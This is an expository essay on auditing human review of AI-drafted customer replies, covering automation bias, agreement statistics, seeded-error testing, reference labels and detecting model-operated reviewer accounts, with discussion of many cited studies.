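In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied when people fail to correct a wrong AI suggestion. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which were paired with a wrong figure.

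Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These workers marked fewer suggestions as wrong and missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid the answer that makes extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

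Attitudes to AI mattered more. Some workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the workers may explain this difference, but the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

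Workers also missed some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of suggestions with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. A reply that promises a refund after the deadline is the second kind of error, because it looks fine to someone who doesn't have the policy in mind.

These factors affect agreement because reviewers in the same queue share the same form and often the same attitudes. If rejecting a draft means writing an explanation and approving it takes one click, all five reviewers have an incentive to approve doubtful drafts, and their decisions will match. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another make the corrections. It would be simpler to require a short reason for both approvals and rejections.

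They also warn against using agreement to measure the quality of labels that people made with AI suggestions, since several annotators may have followed the same wrong suggestion. They base this warning on their reading of earlier research. Their experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how much suggestions raise agreement or how many errors the workers would have made unaided.

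### Evidence that suggestions can help

Some of the agreement that AI suggestions add comes from better reviewing. A tired reviewer may approve a draft with the wrong order number, and a flag beside the number could prevent that. Preventing such mistakes makes reviewers both more accurate and more consistent.

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found little harm from giving experts suggestions. The experts marked steps of reasoning in texts by student doctors and student teachers. Some received suggestions from a mediocre model, while two control annotators in each subject never did. On the teaching texts, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 among those with suggestions and 0.69 in the control group, although the two groups' agreement had been level before the suggestions began. On the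 medical texts, agreement differed little between the groups once the researchers excluded one phase in which a control annotator had worked very differently from everyone else.

Schulz and colleagues also compared annotators across the groups. On the teaching texts, an annotator who saw suggestions and one who did not had an alpha of 0.68, about the same as two who did not. Annotators who saw the suggestions agreed with the model slightly more than the others did, by about 0.1, which the researchers judged to be a negligible bias. That seems reasonable for experts who accepted only a little over half of the suggestions. But the extra agreement on the teaching texts appeared only between people who had seen the same suggestions. If the suggestions had mainly prevented slips, those people should also have agreed more with the control group. Each group had only two people, so the evidence is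 weak either way.

The largest gain was in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a study of 21 students who sorted German tweets about Covid-19 measures into four categories. Beck and colleagues split the students into three groups of seven and measured agreement and accuracy on 60 tweets that experts had already labelled.

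| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 0.78 | 91% |
| Suggestions from a model updated with the student's own labels | 0.65 | 83% |

The students with suggestions agreed more and were more often right, but the 60 tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers used to build the model. The fixed model's suggestions were right on 97% of the 60, whereas the model had been right on only 68% of the expert-labelled tweets that the researchers held back when testing it. A student who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored 97% on the test and probably much less on ordinary tweets. The students rejected over a quarter of suggestions overall, so they were not simply copying. The result shows that good suggestions can make novices both consistent and accurate, but it is much weaker evidence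 about suggestions of ordinary quality.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions expressed in 40 Polish texts. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, on 70% to 80% of labels. When the researchers then hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. This is a fair reason to show suggestions in routine work, though two annotators and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect on agreement.

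In the final figures, the annotators scored 0.79 with each other on a measure calculated like agreement on rejections, but 0.82 and 0.80 with the model. Two people who each agree with the model more than with each other may both be following it. Or they may be making separate mistakes that the model avoids, so the pattern is a reason to investigate, not proof of copying.

### What a high assisted figure shows

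Papers continue to report high agreement among people who had AI assistance. In one careful example, *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that assesses tissue samples stained to reveal particular proteins. Eight pathologists evaluated 200 images, first alone and then with the model's predictions. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on images from the Human Protein Atlas, a public database, and from 0.74 to 0.76 on those from Stanford.

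The pathologists already agreed at 0.74 on their own, so most of the final 0.76 was not due to the model. Someone who saw only the final figure could not tell this. The rise may have occurred because the pathologists noticed their own mistakes or because they deferred to the model. On the atlas images, the model matched the atlas's labels more often than the unaided pathologists did (79% against 68% for the location of the stain), so moving towards the model would tend to bring them closer to those labels. But the researchers had trained the model on more than ten million images from the same atlas, so it may have learned the atlas's labelling conventions as well as how to read a stain. The pathologists had no such training.

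*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) tested a language model against reference labels built from the model's own output. Two annotators with chemistry expertise first labelled 166 remarks from tutoring sessions separately and agreed on 83%. The researchers then adjusted the model's instructions until its labels closely matched the human ones. Two people then reviewed every label from the model and confirmed or replaced it, and the researchers used the results as their gold standard. The model's average kappas against that standard were 0.79 to 0.84.

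Those kappas show that the model largely reproduced labels that people had accepted after seeing its answers. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that its agreement with people who labelled the same remarks without seeing its answers could be a good deal lower. The researchers chose their method because a disagreement might be the human's mistake and not the model's. They could have allowed for that by asking a third person to choose between the two labels without saying which was the model's, as Berzak and colleagues did.

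### Measuring agreement before the suggestion appears

The simplest safeguard is to record each reviewer's decision before showing the suggestion. For the company's 200 double-reviewed drafts, the procedure would be:

1. The software shows the customer's message and the draft, but not the checker's verdict or anything another reviewer has done.
2. The reviewer approves or rejects the draft, and the software locks and stores that first decision.
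3. The verdict appears, and the reviewer can change the decision.
4. The software stores the final decision separately, and acts on it.

If the company wants to claim that reviewers judge alike, it should calculate agreement from their first decisions, made before they see the AI's verdict. If those decisions give a kappa of 0.29 and the final ones give 0.74, it should report both. The second figure describes agreement in the live queue, where reviewers normally see the verdict, but it is not evidence of independent judgment. The company should also count how many decisions changed towards the verdict and how many changed away from it.

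*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions for AI models, used GPT-5.2 to flag possible problems in its annotators' labels, but calculated agreement from the labels people had made before that check. The model therefore could not raise the agreement figure.

Reviewers should not see one another's decisions either. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a workable arrangement for ten professional annotators. All ten first labelled about 50 trial items, while the researchers answered their questions and rewrote unclear guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each of 1,500 items per dataset without seeing anyone else's labels. Reviewers can therefore discuss the task before the measured work begins, as long as the outcome goes into the written instructions. In the company's queue, blind review means hiding comments, automated scores and "already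 reviewed" marks as well as decisions. Hiding these won't help if reviewers paste the drafts into the same chatbot on their own.

Reviewers who know they will see a verdict after recording their first decision may put less effort into that decision. The company can check for this with a comparison group that never sees verdicts. For each double-reviewed draft, the software would randomly choose whether to show the verdict to both reviewers, only one, or neither.

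The most informative drafts are those where only one of the two reviewers sees the verdict. In the next table, two reviewers agree on 92% of drafts when neither sees the verdict. Showing it to both raises agreement to 96% or 97%, but for different reasons. In the first row, reviewers make independent mistakes, and seeing the verdict halves those mistakes. In the other two rows, each reviewer copies the verdict on 80% of drafts.

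| Effect of the verdicts | Neither reviewer sees them | One sees them | Both see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prevent half of each reviewer's mistakes | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Reviewers copy a checker that is as good as a colleague | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| Reviewers copy a checker that flags at random | 92% | 89% | 96% |

If seeing the AI's suggested verdicts makes reviewer B more accurate, B should also agree more often with a colleague who hasn't seen them. If B is only copying the suggestions, that agreement will stay the same or fall.

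These differences are too small to detect in 200 drafts. Even to tell 92% from 96% reliably, the company would need about 550 double reviews in each group. It can learn more from fewer drafts by looking only at those the checker would reject. Suppose the checker flags 60 of the 1,000 drafts and the software hides 30 of the flags at random. If reviewers reject 26 of the 30 drafts with visible flags but only 10 of the 30 with hidden flags, the flags are clearly influencing them. This test needs only one reviewer per draft. The company should have someone recheck any approved drafts with hidden flags before sending them. It must also find out whether the 16 extra rejections were correct. Seeded errors, which are drafts known to be faulty that the company places in the queue, can help with that.

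### When the AI output is what people are reviewing

The company can hide a checker's verdict from reviewers, but they have to read draft 417 to approve it. Even if B and D judge the draft independently, both read its fluent offer of a full refund before working out whether the customer is entitled to one. If the offer makes both less likely to check, they will agree for a reason unrelated to the refund policy.

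For a sample of cases, the company could have reviewers decide what the customer is entitled to before they see the AI's draft. The software would first show only the customer's message and the order details. The reviewer would enter an answer, such as "no refund, bought five weeks ago", and then see the draft. Agreement on those first answers would show whether reviewers understand the policy in the same way. A mismatch between the reviewer's answer and the draft would also draw attention to errors. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for the double-reviewed sample or for replies that promise money.

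A comparison could show whether starting from an AI draft leads to worse replies. One group of staff would write replies to old messages from scratch while another edited the AI system's drafts. A third group, without knowing which replies began as drafts, would then judge the cases where the two replies differed in substance. Berzak and colleagues used this design.

The company could also give two reviewers different drafts for the same message. For example, the AI system could write two replies to each of 50 old messages, one granting the refund and one refusing it. B would review one version and D the other, and nothing would go to the customer. If they approved both, an agreement figure calculated from approvals would count a match, even though the outcomes are opposite and at least one of the replies must be wrong. The company should therefore compare what the approved replies promise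 as well as which button each reviewer pressed.

Contradictory drafts from two different AI systems are also a sign that a case needs closer attention. Berzak and colleagues proposed that people review the labels on which several programs agree and label the rest from scratch. In their experiment, the labels on which both parsers agreed were nearly as good as human-based ones. But two language models can rely on the same outdated refund rule, just as two reviewers can.

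## Testing whether agreed decisions are correct

To find out whether its reviewers are right, the company has to compare their decisions with something other than each other's. Suppose two people each review all 1,000 replies, 50 of which are faulty, and each rejects 10 of the faulty replies and nothing else. If their catches are independent, they both catch about 2 of the same faulty replies (a fifth of a fifth of 50), each catches another 8 alone, and both miss the other 32. They disagree on 16 replies, so they agree on 98.4%. Since each rejects 1% of replies, chance would produce 98.02% agreement, and kappa is (0.984 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19.

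Now suppose both reviewers catch the same 10 faults. Agreement and kappa are perfect, but both approve the other 40 faulty replies. The table also includes two much better reviewers, who each catch 40 faults independently.

| | Faults each reviewer catches | Percent agreement | Kappa | Faulty replies both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewers, independent catches | 10 of 50 | 98.4% | 0.19 | 32 |
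| Weak reviewers, same catches | 10 of 50 | 100% | 1 | 40 |
| Strong reviewers, independent catches | 40 of 50 | 98.4% | 0.79 | 2 |

The first and last pairs agree equally often, although the first pair approves sixteen times as many faulty replies. Kappa differs between those two pairs, but it is highest for the pair that approves the most faulty replies.

Something similar seems to have happened in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026). Two language students read each of 22 TED talks and marked which sentences expressed an evaluation. Agreement on the Entertainment talks was among the highest for any subject when only the students were compared, but among the lowest when the researchers added a senior linguist's labels. The students apparently shared a reading that the linguist did not. The task was subjective and there was only one linguist,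 so this is weaker evidence than a test with clear right answers would provide.

### Inferring accuracy without an answer key

Under certain assumptions, reviewers' decisions can indicate how accurate the reviewers are. If two reviewers never reject a sound reply and miss faults independently, the total number of faults is roughly the number one caught times the number the other caught, divided by the number both caught. For the first pair in the table, that is 10 × 10/2, or 50, which is correct. For the second pair, it is 10 × 10/10, or 10, and the company would conclude that its reviewers had found every fault.

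The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), which calls the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing. It describes each reviewer by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person approves or rejects when a reply is sound and when it is faulty. Nobody knows in advance which replies are faulty, so the software estimates the faults and the error rates in turn:

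1. It starts with a guess about each reply, such as the majority decision.
2. Treating those guesses as the truth, it calculates each reviewer's error rates.
3. It uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is faulty, so that more accurate reviewers count for more.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The resulting probabilities are more useful than a vote count. Suppose the method estimates that 5% of replies are faulty, and that two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and wrongly reject 2% of sound replies. A reply that both approve then has a 0.2% chance of being faulty. The chance is 99% if both reject it and 30% if they disagree, so the company could send disputed replies to a supervisor.

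Those figures come from multiplying the reviewers' error rates together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given whether the reply is actually faulty. If the second reviewer copies the first, a reply that both approve has a 1.1% chance of being faulty, five times the model's figure, and a reply that both reject has only a 68% chance of being faulty. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also assumes that each person's behaviour stays constant, so a reviewer who becomes careless over the course of a day doesn't fit the model either.

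With only two yes-or-no decisions per draft, an analyst cannot use the model to estimate the fault rate without assuming something more about the reviewers, even with rotating pairs and unlimited drafts. The company's 200 double reviews fitted both a queue with 4 faulty drafts and accurate reviewers, and a queue with 36 faulty drafts and reviewers who each catch a third of them. A third decision on every draft would help, but the company would need many more than 200 drafts to tell the two cases apart, because all three reviewers would reject only about 3.5 of the 200 drafts in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

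Adding reviewers does not fix shared mistakes. Suppose B and D both learned the old refund rule and C knows the new one. B and D outvote C on late returns, so step 2 counts C's correct rejections as errors and gives C less weight in the next round. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes the judges are independent picks the opposite label from one that accounts for their dependence.

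*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. Newer methods, such as *JABER* (2026), try to model the dependence between judges. When judges agree, JABER tracks two possible explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as more judgments arrive. But if every available reviewer has the same mistaken belief, no calculation based on their decisions alone can detect it.

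### Shared misses among people

People share mistakes even when they work alone and never see an AI suggestion. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When the researchers took the majority answer from seven randomly drawn judgments of each image, even more of the cancerous cells were missed.

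If each reviewer independently has probability *p* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. So when most reviewers would miss a fault, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer is. A queue in which any single rejection blocks a reply avoids this problem because another reviewer can only add catches, though a second reviewer may add very few if the two miss the same things.

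*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) offers a way to measure how much errors overlap. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, or the smaller of the two rates if people always miss the same targets. Nearly all misses were random when the letters were clear and the background was plain, but people repeatedly missed targets that were hard to see.

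The same comparison works for two reviewers if the company knows which drafts are faulty. Suppose two people separately review 60 known faults and each misses 12, or 20%. If they missed faults at random, both would miss about 2.4 of the same ones. If they both missed 9, the formula from Li and colleagues gives (0.15 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.15), or about 0.15. About 9 of the 60 faults would then be ones neither reviewer was likely to notice, and the company should look at what those 9 have in common.

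### Preparing a seeded-error test

The company can test its reviewers with seeded errors, much as many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Threat Image Projection system, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag, so missing it does no harm. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

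Researchers have also seeded errors in text. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment on medical journals in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to peer reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 to 3.0. The hundreds of reviewers presumably included many conscientious ones.

The company first needs to choose realistic faults, which it can collect from customer complaints, past corrections and drafts that reviewers rightly rejected. It can then insert one fault into each of 60 otherwise sound replies. The mixture matters because some faults are much easier to catch than others. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught wrong digits far more often than figures that broke the reporting rules. A test made up of misspelt names and missing digits would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors if they mainly struggle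 with the refund policy.

The test also needs to include omissions, such as a reply that grants a return but leaves out the deadline for posting the item. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People might be better or worse than AI systems at catching omissions, but a test made only of inserted mistakes could not show which.

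Someone who knows the policy should then confirm that a reviewer could detect each fault from the material on the screen. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong AI scores among correct ones that teaching experts were checking. They altered 34 scores but discarded 8 because the right answer was unclear or required outside knowledge. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score. When one of the remaining 26 errors is paired at random with a correct score, the error has the lower rating about 77% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%. Discarding the unclear cases makes the test fair, but it also limits the result to clear faults.

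The seeded replies should have ordinary ticket numbers and dates, arrive at random times and pass through the usual rotation, so that reviewers can't pick them out. Reviewers will read these replies more closely than the rest if all 60 arrive on a Monday morning, or if they recognise the invented customer names. The company can still tell reviewers that it runs such tests. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI could be wrong, without saying that anyone had planted errors.

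The company must also keep seeded replies from reaching customers. It can use copies of messages from closed cases, with the names and order numbers changed, and keep a list of the seeded replies in the program that sends the emails. That program should block every reply on the list, and any linked action such as a refund, whatever the reviewer decides. Before the test begins, an engineer should approve a harmless seeded reply to check that the block works. The company should exclude seeded replies from the approval rates and agreement figures, since they are not part of the AI system's real work.

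### Scoring catches and false rejections

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of the 60 seeded errors. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88% by the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula. With 240 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be 74% to 85%. Individual catch rates are much less certain. If each of the five reviewers sees 12 seeded errors and B catches 10, B's interval runs from 55% to 95%, which is too wide for comparing B with a colleague.

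A rejection should count as catching an error only if the reviewer gives the right reason. Someone who rejects a reply because of a clumsy greeting hasn't noticed that it promises a refund the customer can't have. Without this rule, a strict reviewer would get credit for rejecting faulty replies by luck.

The company also has to measure false rejections, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. It can do this by mixing in 60 replies that policy experts have confirmed are sound. If reviewers reject 3 of them, the false rejection rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the AI system that caught 71 errors might also have reported hundreds of errors that didn't exist.

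The catch rate can then help estimate how many real faults got through. Suppose experts recheck the 60 drafts that reviewers rejected in the ordinary rotation and find that 40 were faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of faults, there were about 40/0.8, or 50, faulty drafts in the queue, and about 10 reached customers. Across the interval for the catch rate, that estimate ranges from 5 to 19. These estimates assume that real faults are as easy to catch as the seeded ones. Litvak says that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the company should be equally cautious about its own seeded faults.

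Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts avoids that assumption. If experts read 200 of the 940 approved drafts and find 2 faulty ones, the estimate is about 9 faulty drafts in total. But with so few faults in the sample, the interval runs from about 3 to 34. The experts may also miss the same faults as the reviewers. Using both methods is sensible, because a large difference between the two estimates would suggest that the seeded errors were unrealistic or that the experts were missing faults.

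### How rare faults affect detection

Reviewers may miss more faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment on this, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved forty sound drafts in a row may be quicker to approve the next one. A second reviewer may not help much. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which one searcher tended to miss a target when the other had missed it, though Becker and colleagues note that the evidence on double reading is mixed.

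Seeding makes faults more common, so it can change the behaviour that the company is trying to measure. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 68.0% of rare targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session with extra seeded targets. In another experiment with two kinds of target, seeding one kind improved detection of that kind only. If the company seeds only late refunds, reviewers may get better at spotting late refunds but not wrong addresses.

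Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. Chen and Howe's seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people reported more real targets but also more false ones, because they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling whether one was there. Epping and colleagues tested a medical labelling platform, which is closer to a working queue and mixes images with known answers into the ordinary ones. When half of the known images were positive instead of a fifth, workers missed fewer of the rare positives among the ordinary images, whose mix had not changed.

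All of this evidence comes from people looking at images, and reading replies may be different. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, they included more borderline items in it. When people received feedback, they instead missed more items in the rare category. The company's reviewers classify drafts and usually get little feedback, so rarity could shift their judgments in either direction.

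Choosing how many errors to seed, and how quickly, therefore involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Adding 60 seeded errors to a queue of 1,000 drafts with 50 real faults raises the share of faulty drafts from 5% to about 10%, and reviewers may catch a higher proportion of faults than usual. Spreading the same 60 over 6,000 drafts raises the share only to about 6%, but the result takes six times as long. This is less of a problem for a company that seeds permanently, as airports do, because the test conditions are also the normal ones.

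### When the reference labels may be wrong

Scoring reviewers requires reference labels, and those labels can be wrong too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on them. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with the help of a deliberately imperfect AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers scored the same answers against the labels from the public repository that supplied the images, then against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists.

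| Reference labels | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Statistically significant in the main analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Radiologist panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | No |

The main analysis left out the other 23 images because the panel considered them indeterminate. Accuracy on the remaining 27 looks high partly because 21 of them showed arthritis, so someone who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. Two other statistical tests using the panel's labels did find a small benefit from the AI system, so the study doesn't show that the system was useless.

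Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images. According to the repository's labels, students changed 116 answers on those images from wrong to right after seeing the AI system's answer, and 26 from right to wrong. The researchers had trained the AI system on other images from the same repository, so the students may have been learning from it how that repository labels doubtful knees. When the researchers counted all 23 images as healthy, or all 23 as arthritic, the benefit was no longer significant.

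This does not prove that the panel was right. Before discussing the images, its three members had a kappa of only 0.18 on a five-grade scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. Their grades were also more severe on average than the repository's, which could reflect stricter standards as easily as errors in the repository. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the results were unstable across two sets of expert labels.

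Reference labels can also favour the AI system if the person who sets them has seen its output. In the study by Dong and colleagues, a researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI system's comments. The AI system's scores differed from those reference scores by an average of 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.85 points from a consensus of the ratings that experts had given before seeing any AI output. The two references differ in other ways as well, but Dong and colleagues treat the second comparison as the main one because those experts had not yet seen AI output.

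An answer key built from past approvals would be risky for the company. If most of those approvals followed the old 60-day refund rule, the key would count E's correct rejections as mistakes and approvals of late refunds as correct. Each reference label should instead cite the written rule that supports it and the date the rule applied. Two policy experts should decide each case separately before they see the AI draft or the reviewers' decisions. Researching the answer after seeing the draft is not a reliable safeguard. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

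The experts should also be able to mark a reply as undecidable, and the company should report how many they mark that way. Suppose the experts later decide that 6 of the 60 seeded replies were not clearly faulty, and that reviewers had approved all 6. The catch rate would rise from 80% to 48 out of 54, or 89%, without any change in the reviewers' decisions. Publishing both rates would show readers how much the result depends on the disputed replies.

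### Careless reviewers and ambiguous rules

Some disagreements have no correct answer until somebody clarifies the rule. Suppose a customer ordered a kettle 33 days ago, but it arrived a week late. The policy allows returns "within 30 days" and doesn't specify whether the period begins with the order or the delivery. B and D both read the draft and the policy carefully, but B counts from delivery and approves the refund, while D counts from the order and rejects it.

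Imamovic and colleagues found disagreements like this as well as apparent lapses. In their guidelines, they told students to label the overall meaning of each sentence, without specifying whether to prioritize what the speaker stated or implied. Students who made different choices produced different labels, and the researchers blamed the guidelines. But when one of two students marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation, the researchers suspected tiredness or inattention, because "badly" is plainly evaluative. They could not confirm this, and the two students also had different native languages.

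The company has better evidence for telling the two apart because it can combine double reviews with hidden repeats and seeded errors.

| Evidence | Suggests a careless reviewer | Suggests an ambiguous rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where disagreements occur | On many kinds of reply, mostly involving one person | On one kind of reply, whoever reviews it |
| Hidden repeats | The reviewer often reverses earlier decisions | Each reviewer usually makes the same decision again |
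| Seeded errors | The reviewer misses plain faults | Both reviewers catch plain faults |
| Response to the other reviewer's reason | "I didn't see that" | "The policy doesn't say that" |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. An unclear rule can also make a conscientious reviewer change their mind from month to month, and a careless reviewer can invent a policy argument afterwards. But if B and D each caught 11 of 12 seeded errors and disagree only about late deliveries, more training in careful reading is unlikely to help. The company should decide when the 30 days begin, add the answer to the instructions and measure agreement again on new drafts.

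Reviewers may still disagree on other cases because the policy deliberately leaves room for judgment, such as whether to refund a loyal customer as a favour. Either decision could be acceptable, so the company should not score one as an error. It could let reviewers pass such cases to a supervisor, or record that both answers are allowed. Telling reviewers to approve whenever in doubt would also raise agreement on the late kettle, without settling whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

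## Showing that a person made the decision

A seeded-error test measures whether the decisions made under an account are correct, whoever makes them. If B's account catches 11 of 12 seeded errors, B may be a careful reader, or a model may be operating the account. Agreement figures don't show who made the decisions either, so a company that wants to claim human review needs other records.

### Why agreement cannot identify who decided

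The formula for alpha uses only the decisions on each draft, not the names of the accounts, which is why it works for rotating pairs. The same approvals and rejections therefore produce the same alpha, regardless of who or what made the decisions.

Even replacing a reviewer with a script that approves every draft may barely change the agreement figures. D's account was used in 80 of the 200 double reviews. Suppose D rejected two of those drafts, one of which a colleague also rejected. If a script had approved all 80 instead, the shared rejection would become a disagreement and D's other rejection would become a match. Percent agreement would stay at exactly 92%, and alpha would fall from 0.29 to 0.23, well inside the company's interval of 0.03 to 0.54. D's approval rate would be a better clue, since someone who normally rejects 3% of drafts has only about a 0.2% chance of approving 200 in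 a row. But the approval rate might not reveal a model that judged the drafts, because it would reject some of them too.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether such a substitution changes alpha. They used existing answers from two groups of people, one that had rated films from 1 to 5 and one that had judged the truth of political statements about Covid-19 on a three-level scale. They replaced one person's answers at a time with those of the model GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha after each swap. For comparison, they also swapped in random answers.

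| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Average alpha, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Average alpha, random answers replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Largest change counted as negligible (average) | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

He and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the swap changes alpha by more than a set margin. A small p-value is therefore evidence that any change is smaller than the margin, whereas in most tests it is evidence of a difference. They based the margin on how much alpha differed between two groups of people doing the same task. The film result (p = 0.004) supports equivalence. The result for political statements (p = 0.155) does not, but it isn't evidence that the model behaved differently from a person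 either.

Average alpha hardly changed on the political statements, so the averages He and colleagues report don't support their claim that the model lowered reliability there. The margin varied a lot between runs, which may have made the test hard to pass.

Neither result is strong evidence alone. The people agreed so little that adding another rater could barely lower their agreement, and even random answers only lowered alpha from 0.098 to 0.090 on the political statements. The test also treats each resampled alpha as a separate observation, so researchers can get a smaller p by drawing more resamples. The one sign of the model was that its political answers avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale. That pattern could not appear on a form that offers only "approve" and "reject".

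*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides better evidence because the people in the study agreed more. The three researchers repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. Each researcher worked separately, following written instructions, and labelled 100 texts per study. They also gave the same texts and instructions to 13 models.

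In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models had 0.29 to 0.44. These models agreed with the researchers about as much as the researchers agreed with one another.

The models had trouble with the same texts as the people, so an auditor may not be able to tell a model from a person by which cases it finds difficult. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched one researcher on about 89% of texts when the other two researchers agreed, but on only 66% when those two disagreed.

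Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. These workers agreed with the researchers less than the recent models did, so an auditor who judged accounts by agreement alone might suspect the crowd workers and clear the models. However, the researchers had no training or practice round, and members of an experienced review team might agree with each other more closely than any model agrees with them.

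Unusually high agreement isn't a reliable warning sign either. Two accounts operated by the same model would probably agree very often, but better instructions can also raise agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague instructions for one study, their own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Comparing the decisions with a model's can reveal a little more. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how much workers' answers have in common beyond what a model's answers would explain. The company would have its own model judge the 200 drafts, then look separately at those the model would approve and those it would reject. If B and D still tended to reject the same drafts within each group, the model's verdicts could not explain their agreement. If both had copied that model or answered at random, this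 pattern would not appear.

The method works only if the company's model gives answers similar to those of the model the workers used. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated cheats, and expect it to catch people who copy some of their answers but not those who combine their own judgment with the model's in more complicated ways. The company's four shared rejections are also far too few. A low score would be poor grounds for accusing anyone, because a conscientious reviewer who notices exactly what the model notices would get one too.

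### AI use by paid online workers

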